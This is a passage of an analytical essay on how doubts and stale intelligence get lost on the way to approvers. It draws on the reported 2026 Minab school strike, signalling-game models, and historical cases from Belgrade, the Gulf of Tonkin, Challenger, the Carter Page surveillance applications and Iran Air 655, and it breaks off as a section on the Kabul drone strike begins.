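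What the analyst wrote down is less clear. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, and the Los Angeles Times repeats a New York Times report that an analyst noticed it appeared to be one and told one other person. But the article doesn't quote the entry in the tool, and describes it as remarks on changes at the site. The wording matters because identifying a building as a school should take it off a target list, while mentioning a new wall only gives someone a reason to check the site again.

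The Los Angeles Times also repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the walls, entrances and play area had appeared, and should already have shown a school. The label must then have been older than the images, so anyone who judged its age by the date of the imagery would have thought it newer than it was. The right date for the third step was the date of the observation that first led somebody to conclude that the building was military.

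The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in entries. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, called it "unable to meet current needs", and the database's replacement is years late. The Los Angeles Times reports that Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still makes MIDB the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists of protected sites. A planner who found the Minab building on the target list and then checked the no-strike list would have consulted the same database twice. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date.

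Commanders may also have known that the target records were old. CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts that Iranian targets needed a fresh check, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside. Cohen writes that three people told CNN this, and that two of them gave "expediency" as the reason. Aydogan (2026), summarising the CNN report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old, and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites before fixed ones. According to Straight Arrow News, US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

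These two failures need different remedies. No commander could have found the analyst's remark in the target file, which was a failure of coverage. If CNN's sources are right, the failure of detection was that commanders ignored visible alerts that the records were old and approved the strikes anyway.

The alerts would not have shown which sites had changed. At the illustrative rate of 2% a year, a site with a ten-year-old record has an 18% chance of having a new use. Commanders who saw alerts on many fixed targets could accept that risk for all of them, or hold the targets back until someone had checked them again. A full update would have been slow. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, it needed more than a year to finish the critical ones.

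The timetable in February 2026 left little time for such checks. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the order left less time to finalise targets. Much of the work of preparing target lists used to take hours, but staff did it in several minutes. Haste in February cannot explain, however, why the label had remained uncorrected since the mid-2010s. Albergotti's sources think the compound probably came from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, so there had been years to correct the label.

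Pentagon doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, according to the same article. The vetting must have either left out the Minab building or failed to correct its label.

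Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one, the Los Angeles Times reports. Officials blamed the lack of a review on the cuts and on a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. The review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. It would have included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around the target, so it would have had a fair chance of finding the school, but the officials could not say whether it would have been enough.

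Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it was unclear why they did. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and lets officers plan strikes in one program. The staff's expectation is close to the automation bias that experimenters have studied, except that they were relying on a warning the software may never have been designed to give.

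Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. Another person said that after the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that this has already caught some anomalies.

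So a commander who asked who would know if the building had changed had several plausible answers, but none would have helped. The analyst's remark was in a separate system, the one remaining member of the civilian harm team had no part in the planning, and Maven's maker says that finding bad intelligence was not its job. The lack of objections from them was therefore almost no evidence that the building was still military.

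### What remains in dispute

The type of missile and the American military's own first assessments make it very likely that the United States was responsible, but President Trump has disputed this. In March he said Iran had done it, and in June he said, "I don't think it was us". In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated, Cohen reports.

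According to Stewart and Zengerle, a US commander said in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The Associated Press also reports that the school was inside the same walled compound as a Guard base, though behind its own fence. The two accounts are compatible, but the commander described the building's surroundings and left out what it was used for. Some pupils were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, and neither fact makes the school a military building.

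The reports disagree more substantially about the role of artificial intelligence. The New York Times reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. The later Los Angeles Times account, whose sources include officials directly involved in the investigation, lists overreliance on AI among the causes.

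These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti is probably right that people created the false label and failed to correct it. The later account is about a different step, in which other people trusted software to find errors in the data. Albergotti's claim that AI would have done better is untested, and depends on somebody telling the software to look for changes.

The legal dispute is about how much checking was possible, because international law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to the Los Angeles Times, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do so, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report. A senior administration official told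 the newspaper that "The United States does not target civilians", which denies intent but does not address whether the checking was adequate.

A rough estimate suggests that a basic check was feasible even for a long list. If one person needs ten minutes to search the internet for a site and compare an old satellite image with a new one, a thousand sites would take 167 hours, or about one working day for 20 people. This check would miss well-hidden changes, but a school with a painted playground and a business listing was not well hidden. Software could make the first pass. The Los Angeles Times mentions automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, with people reviewing whatever looks odd.

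The Pentagon's report might settle some of these questions. Investigators submitted it to Centcom in April, but a US official told Cohen that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Cohen's other sources said leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

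In October The Straits Times described a provision in a House bill that would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completion. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing. The United States had still not directly accepted responsibility after the November midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*. The report was not known to have been published by early December 2026.

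### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The New York Times compared the use of old data at Minab to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA meant to identify the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, but it used outdated maps and what the newspaper calls "poor tradecraft", and gave the military the embassy as the target instead. Military planners, assuming that the CIA had verified the site, ordered the strike, which killed three Chinese citizens.

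Unlike the label at Minab, which had once been true, the CIA's identification in Belgrade was wrong from the start. Someone who asked whether the arms agency had moved could have been correctly told that it hadn't, and still bombed the embassy. The strike depended on two claims, that the arms agency was a military target and that it occupied the targeted building. A planner who listed them separately would have had to ask how anyone knew the second one, which would have led back to the maps.

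Checking a target's coordinates against a database of protected sites offers limited help with this kind of mistake. The check protects an embassy only if the database has its current address. If the database has an old address or none, the search finds nothing at the target, and the planner may take the empty result as confirmation.

CIA Director George Tenet told a congressional committee in 1999 that "Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort". He said it had suffered because the agency had spread its staff thin. CNN's sources gave a similar explanation in 2026 for why analysts had not managed to update every Iranian record before the strikes began.

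Staff shortages will probably recur, so a target file should make unfinished checks easy to see. It could have spaces for who last confirmed what the building was used for, the date, and the image or document that person relied on. A blank space would have made it harder for planners in 1999 to assume that the CIA had already checked.

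## Finding doubts that were left out on the way to the approver

A blank space in a target file can show an approver that nobody made a check. She will find it harder to see that somebody made the check but was unsure of the result, because a doubt can drop out whenever someone shortens the report, even if nobody lies. James March and Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). It happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on only the conclusions. The recipient then has little means of judging whether the conclusions are right and has to rely on her trust in the sender.

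In an invented example, a haulage company wants to drive a heavy transformer across an old suspension bridge and needs a county official's approval. Three more people handle the inspector's note after it is written.

| Writer | Text | What the next reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector | "I tested 12 of the 20 hangers. One may have a crack. I couldn't reach the other eight. My load calculation uses the 2011 drawings, and contractors have resurfaced the deck since." | |
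| Team leader | "We tested 12 of 20 hangers and will retest one. Load within limits on the drawings." | The possible crack and the extra weight of the new surface |
| Regional engineer | "Hanger tests complete, one minor follow-up. Load within limits." | The eight untested hangers and the reliance on drawings |
| Head of department | "The bridge passed inspection and can carry the load." | The follow-up |

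Each writer shortened the previous text in a way that a busy colleague might accept. The last line omits the eight untested hangers, a failure of coverage that the official cannot detect by reading that line more carefully. If three people shorten a report in turn and each keeps a given doubt 70% of the time, about 34% of doubts reach the approver.

Confidence also grows as a report passes from writer to writer. Suppose a conclusion rests on three inferences, each 90% likely to be right, and each writer treats the previous one's inference as fact. The final writer feels 90% sure of the conclusion, but the chance that all three inferences are right is 73%.

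An organisation has to leave some findings out of the reports it passes up, since an official who received every inspector's notes would have no time to read them. But in Aghion and Tirole's terms, the team leader who first left out the crack has much of the real authority over the crossing.

### What an interested adviser can credibly convey

The writers in the bridge example had no stake in the answer, but many reporters do. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a reporter can convey. In their model, a sender knows a number, and a receiver has to act on it but can't verify what the sender tells her. Because the two prefer somewhat different actions, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in.

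Suppose a contractor knows how many hours of inspection a machine needs, with every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The plant manager wants to order exactly that many hours, but the contractor wants 10 fewer because inspections interrupt his work. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the distance from the figure they want. If the manager believed the exact figures he reported, the contractor would understate each one by 10 hours. She would learn to add 10, he would take off more, and she could no longer infer the hours needed from his figures.

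At most two reports remain credible, "under 70 hours" and "over 70 hours". The manager orders the midpoint of the reported range, which is 35 or 85 hours. If the contractor knows that the machine needs 70 hours, he would like 60. That is 25 hours from either order, so he has no reason to prefer either report. If it needs 75, he would like 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so he truthfully reports "over 70 hours".

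If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the two people's wishes differ by *b*, the maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Adjacent ranges differ in width by 4*b*.

| Hours by which the contractor wants less inspection | Most reports that can be credible | Manager's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 8 hours |
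| 10 | 2 | 18 hours |
| 25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 29 hours |

With a disagreement of 2 hours, the five ranges are 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 hours wide, from lowest to highest. The contractor, who dislikes long inspections, can therefore be more precise when the machine needs a longer one. An approver can give more weight to a specific statement that goes against the adviser's interest than to one that serves it.

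Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof of the general result and supplied a correct version, and the theorem stands. Its practical limits come from its assumptions that the sender can lie without penalty, that the receiver has no way to check, and that she knows how far his wishes differ from hers. The contractor could credibly say more if he could lose his licence for a false report, or if the manager could open the machine afterwards. The model's predictions can also be too optimistic, because in one of its possible outcomes the manager ignores everything the contractor tells her and he has no reason to say anything useful.

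### When silence should count against a reporter

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) studied a reporter who can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. He showed that buyers will expect whatever a salesman withholds about a product to be unfavourable.

Suppose each supplier has a test certificate that scores his valve from 0 to 100, and he can show it to the buyer or withhold it. If the buyer assumes that withheld certificates average 50, every supplier with a score above 50 will show his. The remaining certificates then average 25, so every supplier with a score above 25 has a reason to show his too. This continues until only the supplier with the worst score gains nothing by showing it, so the buyer should treat a withheld certificate as a score near zero. An approver can reason the same way about an engineer who says a part is safe and has the test results but doesn't show them.

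But *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that Milgrom's reasoning fails when the receiver doesn't know whether the sender has the information. If there is an 80% chance that the supplier tested the valve, a supplier with a score below about 31 does better by staying silent, because the buyer may think it never tested. About 55% of silent suppliers are then hiding a bad score, and the buyer can't tell which. If the chance is 99%, only scores below about 9 stay hidden. Asking "Has anyone tested this?" before asking for the result can therefore reveal a lot, provided that the approver can check the answer or punish a false one.

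The reasoning also fails if the supplier can forge a certificate, or if showing it would do serious harm, such as exposing a secret source. It doesn't help with subjects the approver has never heard of. The approver also can't learn anything from a reporter's silence about a fact the reporter never received, such as the analyst's unheeded remark about the Minab school.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum between Milgrom's model, in which the reporter cannot lie, and Crawford and Sobel's, in which the reporter can lie freely. Most situation reports fall somewhere between the two. An approver can move a report closer to Milgrom's case by asking for records that are hard to fake.

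### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack, and President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases. The second attack never happened. Hanyok's *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* gives the most detailed account of what American listening posts had heard. Hanyok was a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

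That evening a Marine listening post in South Vietnam sent a top-priority warning of an operation against the destroyers. The Marines had inferred the target, which the intercepted message didn't name. A Navy post in the Philippines read the same message as an instruction about refuelling a damaged boat. It gave its translation a lower priority, so the translation came out about two hours after the shooting stopped. Almost as the destroyers opened fire, the Marines reported that the torpedo boat in their warning needed a tow. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, did not know that the warning was an interpretation.

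Radar contacts appeared and vanished for two hours, and the *Turner Joy* fired more than 300 rounds. Pilots overhead saw the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Herrick and his officers eventually realised that most of the "torpedoes" on their sonar were the noise of their own ships turning sharply. Herrick radioed that the action "leaves many doubts" and suggested a thorough air search in the morning. In a later message he said that the *Maddox* had "never positively identified a boat as such".

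Washington received these doubts the same day. Johnson had approved the strikes by 2 p.m. Washington time. At about that time, Admiral Sharp, a senior commander in the Pacific, told the Pentagon that many of the contacts appeared doubtful. Half an hour later, the NSA issued a translation in which a North Vietnamese officer seemed to report that his side had "sacrificed two ships". Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of which came from that single translation.

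Hanyok argues that the NSA had combined two separate messages. The Navy post had translated the phrase as two "comrades", and the sender had the message ready barely an hour after the first shots, while the supposed battle was still going on. The part about losses probably described the fighting of 2 August. A linguist who worked there remembered that analysts could not decide which night the message referred to, and Hanyok compares their choice to a coin toss. The translation McNamara saw did not mention that uncertainty.

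Some of the uncertainty did reach the president. Johnson wrote in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men. But according to Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, Johnson had made doubts unwelcome. Cline said officials had orders to give the facts "with no elaboration on the nature of the evidence", and that Johnson "did not like to deal with uncertainties".

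The omissions continued after the strikes. Hanyok found 59 intelligence products relevant to the night of 4 August, but an NSA chronology of October 1964 included only six, all of which could suggest hostile intent. The chronology came too late to affect Johnson's decision, but it later became the basis of what the agency gave to Senate committees. Hanyok published his findings in a classified journal in 2001, and the agency released them in 2005. Senior officials had reportedly tried to prevent the release, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation.

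In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepts that there was no attack but disputes that the agency misled anyone. He writes that it sent all its intercepts to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers. He also quotes McNamara's testimony that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor", and describes the chronology as an internal history. In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok replies that when analysts learned that the boats in the first warning could not have attacked, they speculated about boats from another base. He had calculated that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour.

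Both men may be right about distribution. A reader could have found the contradiction with all 59 products and enough time, but not from the agency's summaries. Giles is right that missing intercepts cannot fully explain the decision, because Herrick's doubts about the eyewitness evidence had also reached the Pentagon.

Two steps could have tested the report before the bombing. McNamara could have asked where the boats in the first warning were, which would have led to the news about the tow. He could also have waited for Herrick's search, since the strike aircraft did not take off until 10:30 a.m. local time, hours after dawn. On 18 September two other destroyers fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris while they prepared a strike. Searchers found nothing, not even an oil slick, and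 Johnson did not retaliate. The August experience and the war powers Congress had since given him may also have influenced that choice.

### The Challenger launch, January 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced who had been told of their warning.

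Contractors certified their parts to project managers at NASA's centres. The project managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and he reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. In a first telephone conference on 27 January, Judson Lovingood of the Marshall Space Flight Center understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and recommended alerting Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to take the matter higher.

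The second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching if the rubber O-ring seals were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. Cold makes the rubber stiff, and Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly later compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. After the flight at 53°F, he had seen black soot beyond the first seal. But a launch at 75°F had also left some soot, and he admitted he couldn't put a number on the danger.

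George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but wouldn't launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later explained the reversal: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." At earlier reviews, the company had always had to prove that its rocket was ready. Since the data could not settle the question, the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the commission that the managers called the effect of temperature inconclusive and "therefore" recommended a launch.

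Reinartz then asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly still opposed the launch, but he thought that managers had the right to overrule him and that he had done all he could.

| Official | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| Reinartz, and booster manager Lawrence Mulloy | The engineers' objections and Thiokol's reversal |
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | In the evening, that Thiokol staff had a concern about the cold. At about 5 a.m., that everyone had agreed to launch |
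| Aldrich | At 11:30 p.m., from Mulloy, that rough seas could delay recovery of the used boosters |
| Moore | Nothing about the argument |

Mulloy told the commission that the problem was for his level to handle, that the launch broke no rule, and that he and his colleagues settled many problems without telling Aldrich or Moore. Lucas said that the "reporting chain" didn't require him to tell them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The seals had been under a formal launch constraint since July 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row, but Moore and Aldrich knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Moore could not have learned of the seal problem from the flight's readiness papers either, because it did not appear anywhere in the several-inch stack.

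The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. Statements made after a disaster deserve some scepticism, because people are reluctant to admit that they would have gone ahead anyway. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice is better evidence, because it came before anyone knew the outcome. The simplest remedy that night would have been to send Aldrich the charts with Lund's original recommendation, which had already reached the launch site by fax.

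### The surveillance applications on Carter Page

In October 2016 the FBI applied to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected Russian agent. The court approved the application and, in 2017, three renewals. Nobody represents the target in these cases, so the judge relies on the government to disclose facts that weaken its own argument.

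The Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported in December 2019 that the four applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had left out that another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" until 2013, and that he had told that agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 agents interviewed Steele's main source, whose account conflicted with those reports, but the FBI did not tell the court about the conflict in the later renewals. In June 2017 an FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an e-mail so that it described Page as "not a source" for the other agency. He pleaded guilty in 2020.

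The FBI already had a safeguard called the Woods procedures, which require agents to keep a file with a document supporting each fact in an application. A reviewer can use the file to catch unsupported statements. It is much less useful for finding omissions, because a fact left out of the application gives the reviewer nothing to check. The agents' notes from interviewing Steele's source would have revealed the conflict, but the judge did not have them.

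Horowitz's staff then examined 29 other applications. In March 2020 they reported that the FBI couldn't find the file for four of them, and that the other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 each on average. The department investigated and told the court of 209 errors, four of which it considered material, meaning they could affect the decision. Horowitz's full audit in 2021 counted more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures.

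These figures conflict less than they seem. A statement can be true even if its supporting document is missing, so failures of procedure will outnumber factual errors. The department's figures suggest that most errors were minor and that the Page applications were unusually bad. But the auditors mainly compared each application with its file, a check that could reveal few omissions. The low number of material errors is therefore weak evidence that agents had told judges everything important. The department later conceded that at least the last two Page orders lacked sufficient grounds.

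Judging errors one at a time can also understate their combined effect. Suppose the facts in an application make its central claim 60% likely, but agents omitted five independent facts, each of which would cut the odds by a fifth. Adding one of them lowers the probability only to about 55%, so each omission looks minor, but adding all five lowers it to about 33%.

### Ways to bring out a doubt

The three cases can show where a question would have uncovered a doubt, but not how often such questions work in general, because investigators seldom study approvals that went well.

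An approver can ask for the strongest evidence against the action, but the wording matters. Reinartz asked a whole conference if anyone disagreed just after Thiokol had announced its official position, so an engineer could have objected only by contradicting his employer in front of its customer. An approver can instead ask one person by name for a fact: "What is the best evidence that this is unsafe, and who has it?" Cline's account of Johnson suggests that this works better before the approver reveals which answer she wants. An adviser with a stake in the decision may still offer a weak objection that he can easily answer, so the approver should ask for the record behind it.

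An approver who talks directly to the dissenter can hear the doubt without anyone else shortening it. Lucas's testimony suggests that a conversation with Boisjoly would have changed his mind. But Thiokol's managers heard Boisjoly in person, looked at his photographs and overruled him. Direct contact helps more doubts reach the approver, but it doesn't ensure that she responds well to them. The dissenter may also be wrong, so the approver should hear the reply as well. She should make the contact herself, because a junior engineer who telephones the head of a programme uninvited risks harming his career.

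A stated duty to disclose adverse facts makes silence easier to interpret. The government already had a duty to be candid with the surveillance court, but the Page applications show that this wasn't enough. In March 2020 the court began requiring FBI officials to attest that an application contained all the information that might raise doubts about it. An official who signs but leaves out a known fact has made a false attestation, which makes lying riskier. The signature can't cover facts the official never learned, so the duty should include asking the people likely to know them. The duty is also hard to enforce, because deliberate omission is much harder to prove than an act like Clinesmith's changing of an e-mail, which prosecutors could show.

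Reporting every doubt would overwhelm the approver with minor ones, which was the reasonable part of Mulloy's defence. A narrower rule could require the reporter to tell the approver when a responsible expert advises against the action, when someone has waived a safety limit, or when a recommendation has changed. Any one of these conditions would have required a call to Aldrich about the seals on the night before the Challenger launch.

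## Deciding when the report and other evidence conflict

An approver who learns of a doubt still has to decide how far it should change her mind. Using probability theory, she can start with the odds that a threat is real and multiply them by the likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the threat isn't real.

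Suppose a sensor checks for attacks, and an attack is under way on 1 in 1,000 occasions. The sensor raises an alarm in 99% of attacks and on 1% of other occasions, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 99. It raises the odds of an attack from 1 to 999 to 99 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. A second, independent sensor, which detects 90% of attacks and has the same false alarm rate, stays silent. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1, so the probability falls to about 1%.

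The first answer surprises people who expect something near 99%. Counting 100,000 occasions shows where it comes from.

| | Attacks | Other occasions | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| First sensor raises an alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| First sensor raises an alarm, second is silent | 10 | 989 | 1% |
| Both sensors raise an alarm | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The starting estimate of how likely an attack is matters as much as the sensors. If an attack were under way on 1 occasion in 10, the same alarm would raise the probability to 92%, and the second sensor's silence would lower it only to 53%. Two officers who start with different estimates can therefore read the same evidence correctly and still disagree, so they should compare those estimates before they argue about the sensors.

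Silence from the second sensor is also weaker evidence when the sensor has had little time to detect an attack. If an attack had only a 50% chance of coming within its view by now, silence would lower the probability of an attack from 9% to about 5%, and the approver should ask again in a few minutes.

### How a first impression survives contrary evidence

People under pressure often settle on an explanation early and fit each new fact into it. An officer who thinks an aircraft is hostile may count its failure to answer the radio as a hostile sign, although a harmless pilot might not answer either. A fact that is equally likely under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds. If the officer gives five such facts a ratio of 2 each, his estimate of the probability that the aircraft is hostile rises from 9% to 76%, when it should have stayed at 9%.

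Haste makes this worse, because he can immediately accept a fact that fits his explanation but needs time to work out what a contrary fact means. Colleagues who repeat the explanation back to him also make it worse, because he may count each repetition as new evidence.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had received intelligence reports that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there and might attack over the 4 July weekend.

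Rear Admiral Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Times below are in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Airliner's position | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for aircraft coming from Iran |
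| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looked for it in the airline schedules |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sent its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor announced a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told its commanders that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it |
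| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Within the last 15 miles, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

The missiles hit 38 seconds after he turned the key, when the airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

The F-14 identification came from a transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. The airliner sent only a type of code that any aircraft can send. The supervisor briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But he had left his equipment set to query the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after selecting the airliner, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never attached that code to the airliner.

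The report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. It came from the tactical information coordinator, whose own screen showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed on what he heard without looking at it. He said of the operators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain's large displays could not show altitude.

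Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how the crew's memories could differ so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously rejects or misperceives facts that don't fit it. Fogarty concluded that the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt" to make the data fit the F-14 he expected.

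This is plausible but unproven. The two experts arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty also thought simpler mistakes were possible. The coordinator may have called out only the shrinking distance, which his listeners took for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit, so some of the testimony about a descent may describe the wreck falling.

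Much of the other evidence that the captain, Will Rogers, relied on could not tell a fighter from an airliner:

- The aircraft was heading for his ship, but the ship was about a mile from the centre line of a civilian air route.
- It did not answer warnings, but its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the wording didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.
- It flew more than three miles from the centre line, but the route was 20 miles wide.
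- The ship detected no radar signals from it, but a fighter can switch its radar off, and the ship could easily have missed an airliner's weather radar.

The reports of a military code and a descent were much stronger evidence, but both were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that Rogers had put the chance of an attack at 10% before he heard them, and had thought a fighter ten times as likely as an airliner to send that code and five times as likely to be descending. The two reports would then have raised his estimate to 85%.

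The frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, and its captain judged it no threat. His reasons included its distance from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar signals. He was judging the danger to the *Sides*, so his conclusion did not show whether the aircraft threatened Rogers's ship. But two crew members on the *Sides* recalled identifying it as an Iranian airliner and reporting this to the officer directing the frigate's weapons, who didn't recall hearing it.

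### Criticism of the investigation

Fogarty found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he had and that nobody was negligent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. These findings are compatible, but the first is mainly a judgment of the captain, with little about the people who gave him false information. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon did fault one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

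The two senior officers who endorsed the investigation report disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that it "may have been pivotal" and that a quick look at the console would have exposed it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

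Crowe also wrote that Rogers had every right to link the aircraft to the gunboats "until proved otherwise". That rule required the airliner's pilot to prove he was harmless without knowing that anyone doubted it. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

Neither Fogarty nor Crowe was well placed to judge independently. Fogarty was director of policy and plans at Central Command, whose forces had shot down the airliner. Crowe had given the public the first account of the incident, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists his errors. He had said the aircraft was diving at over 500 miles an hour outside the air route, but Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the route at a lower speed. The investigators also lacked evidence that only Iran could supply, such as the flight recorder.

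### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul's airport killed 13 Americans, an American drone strike in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours that led to the civilian deaths.

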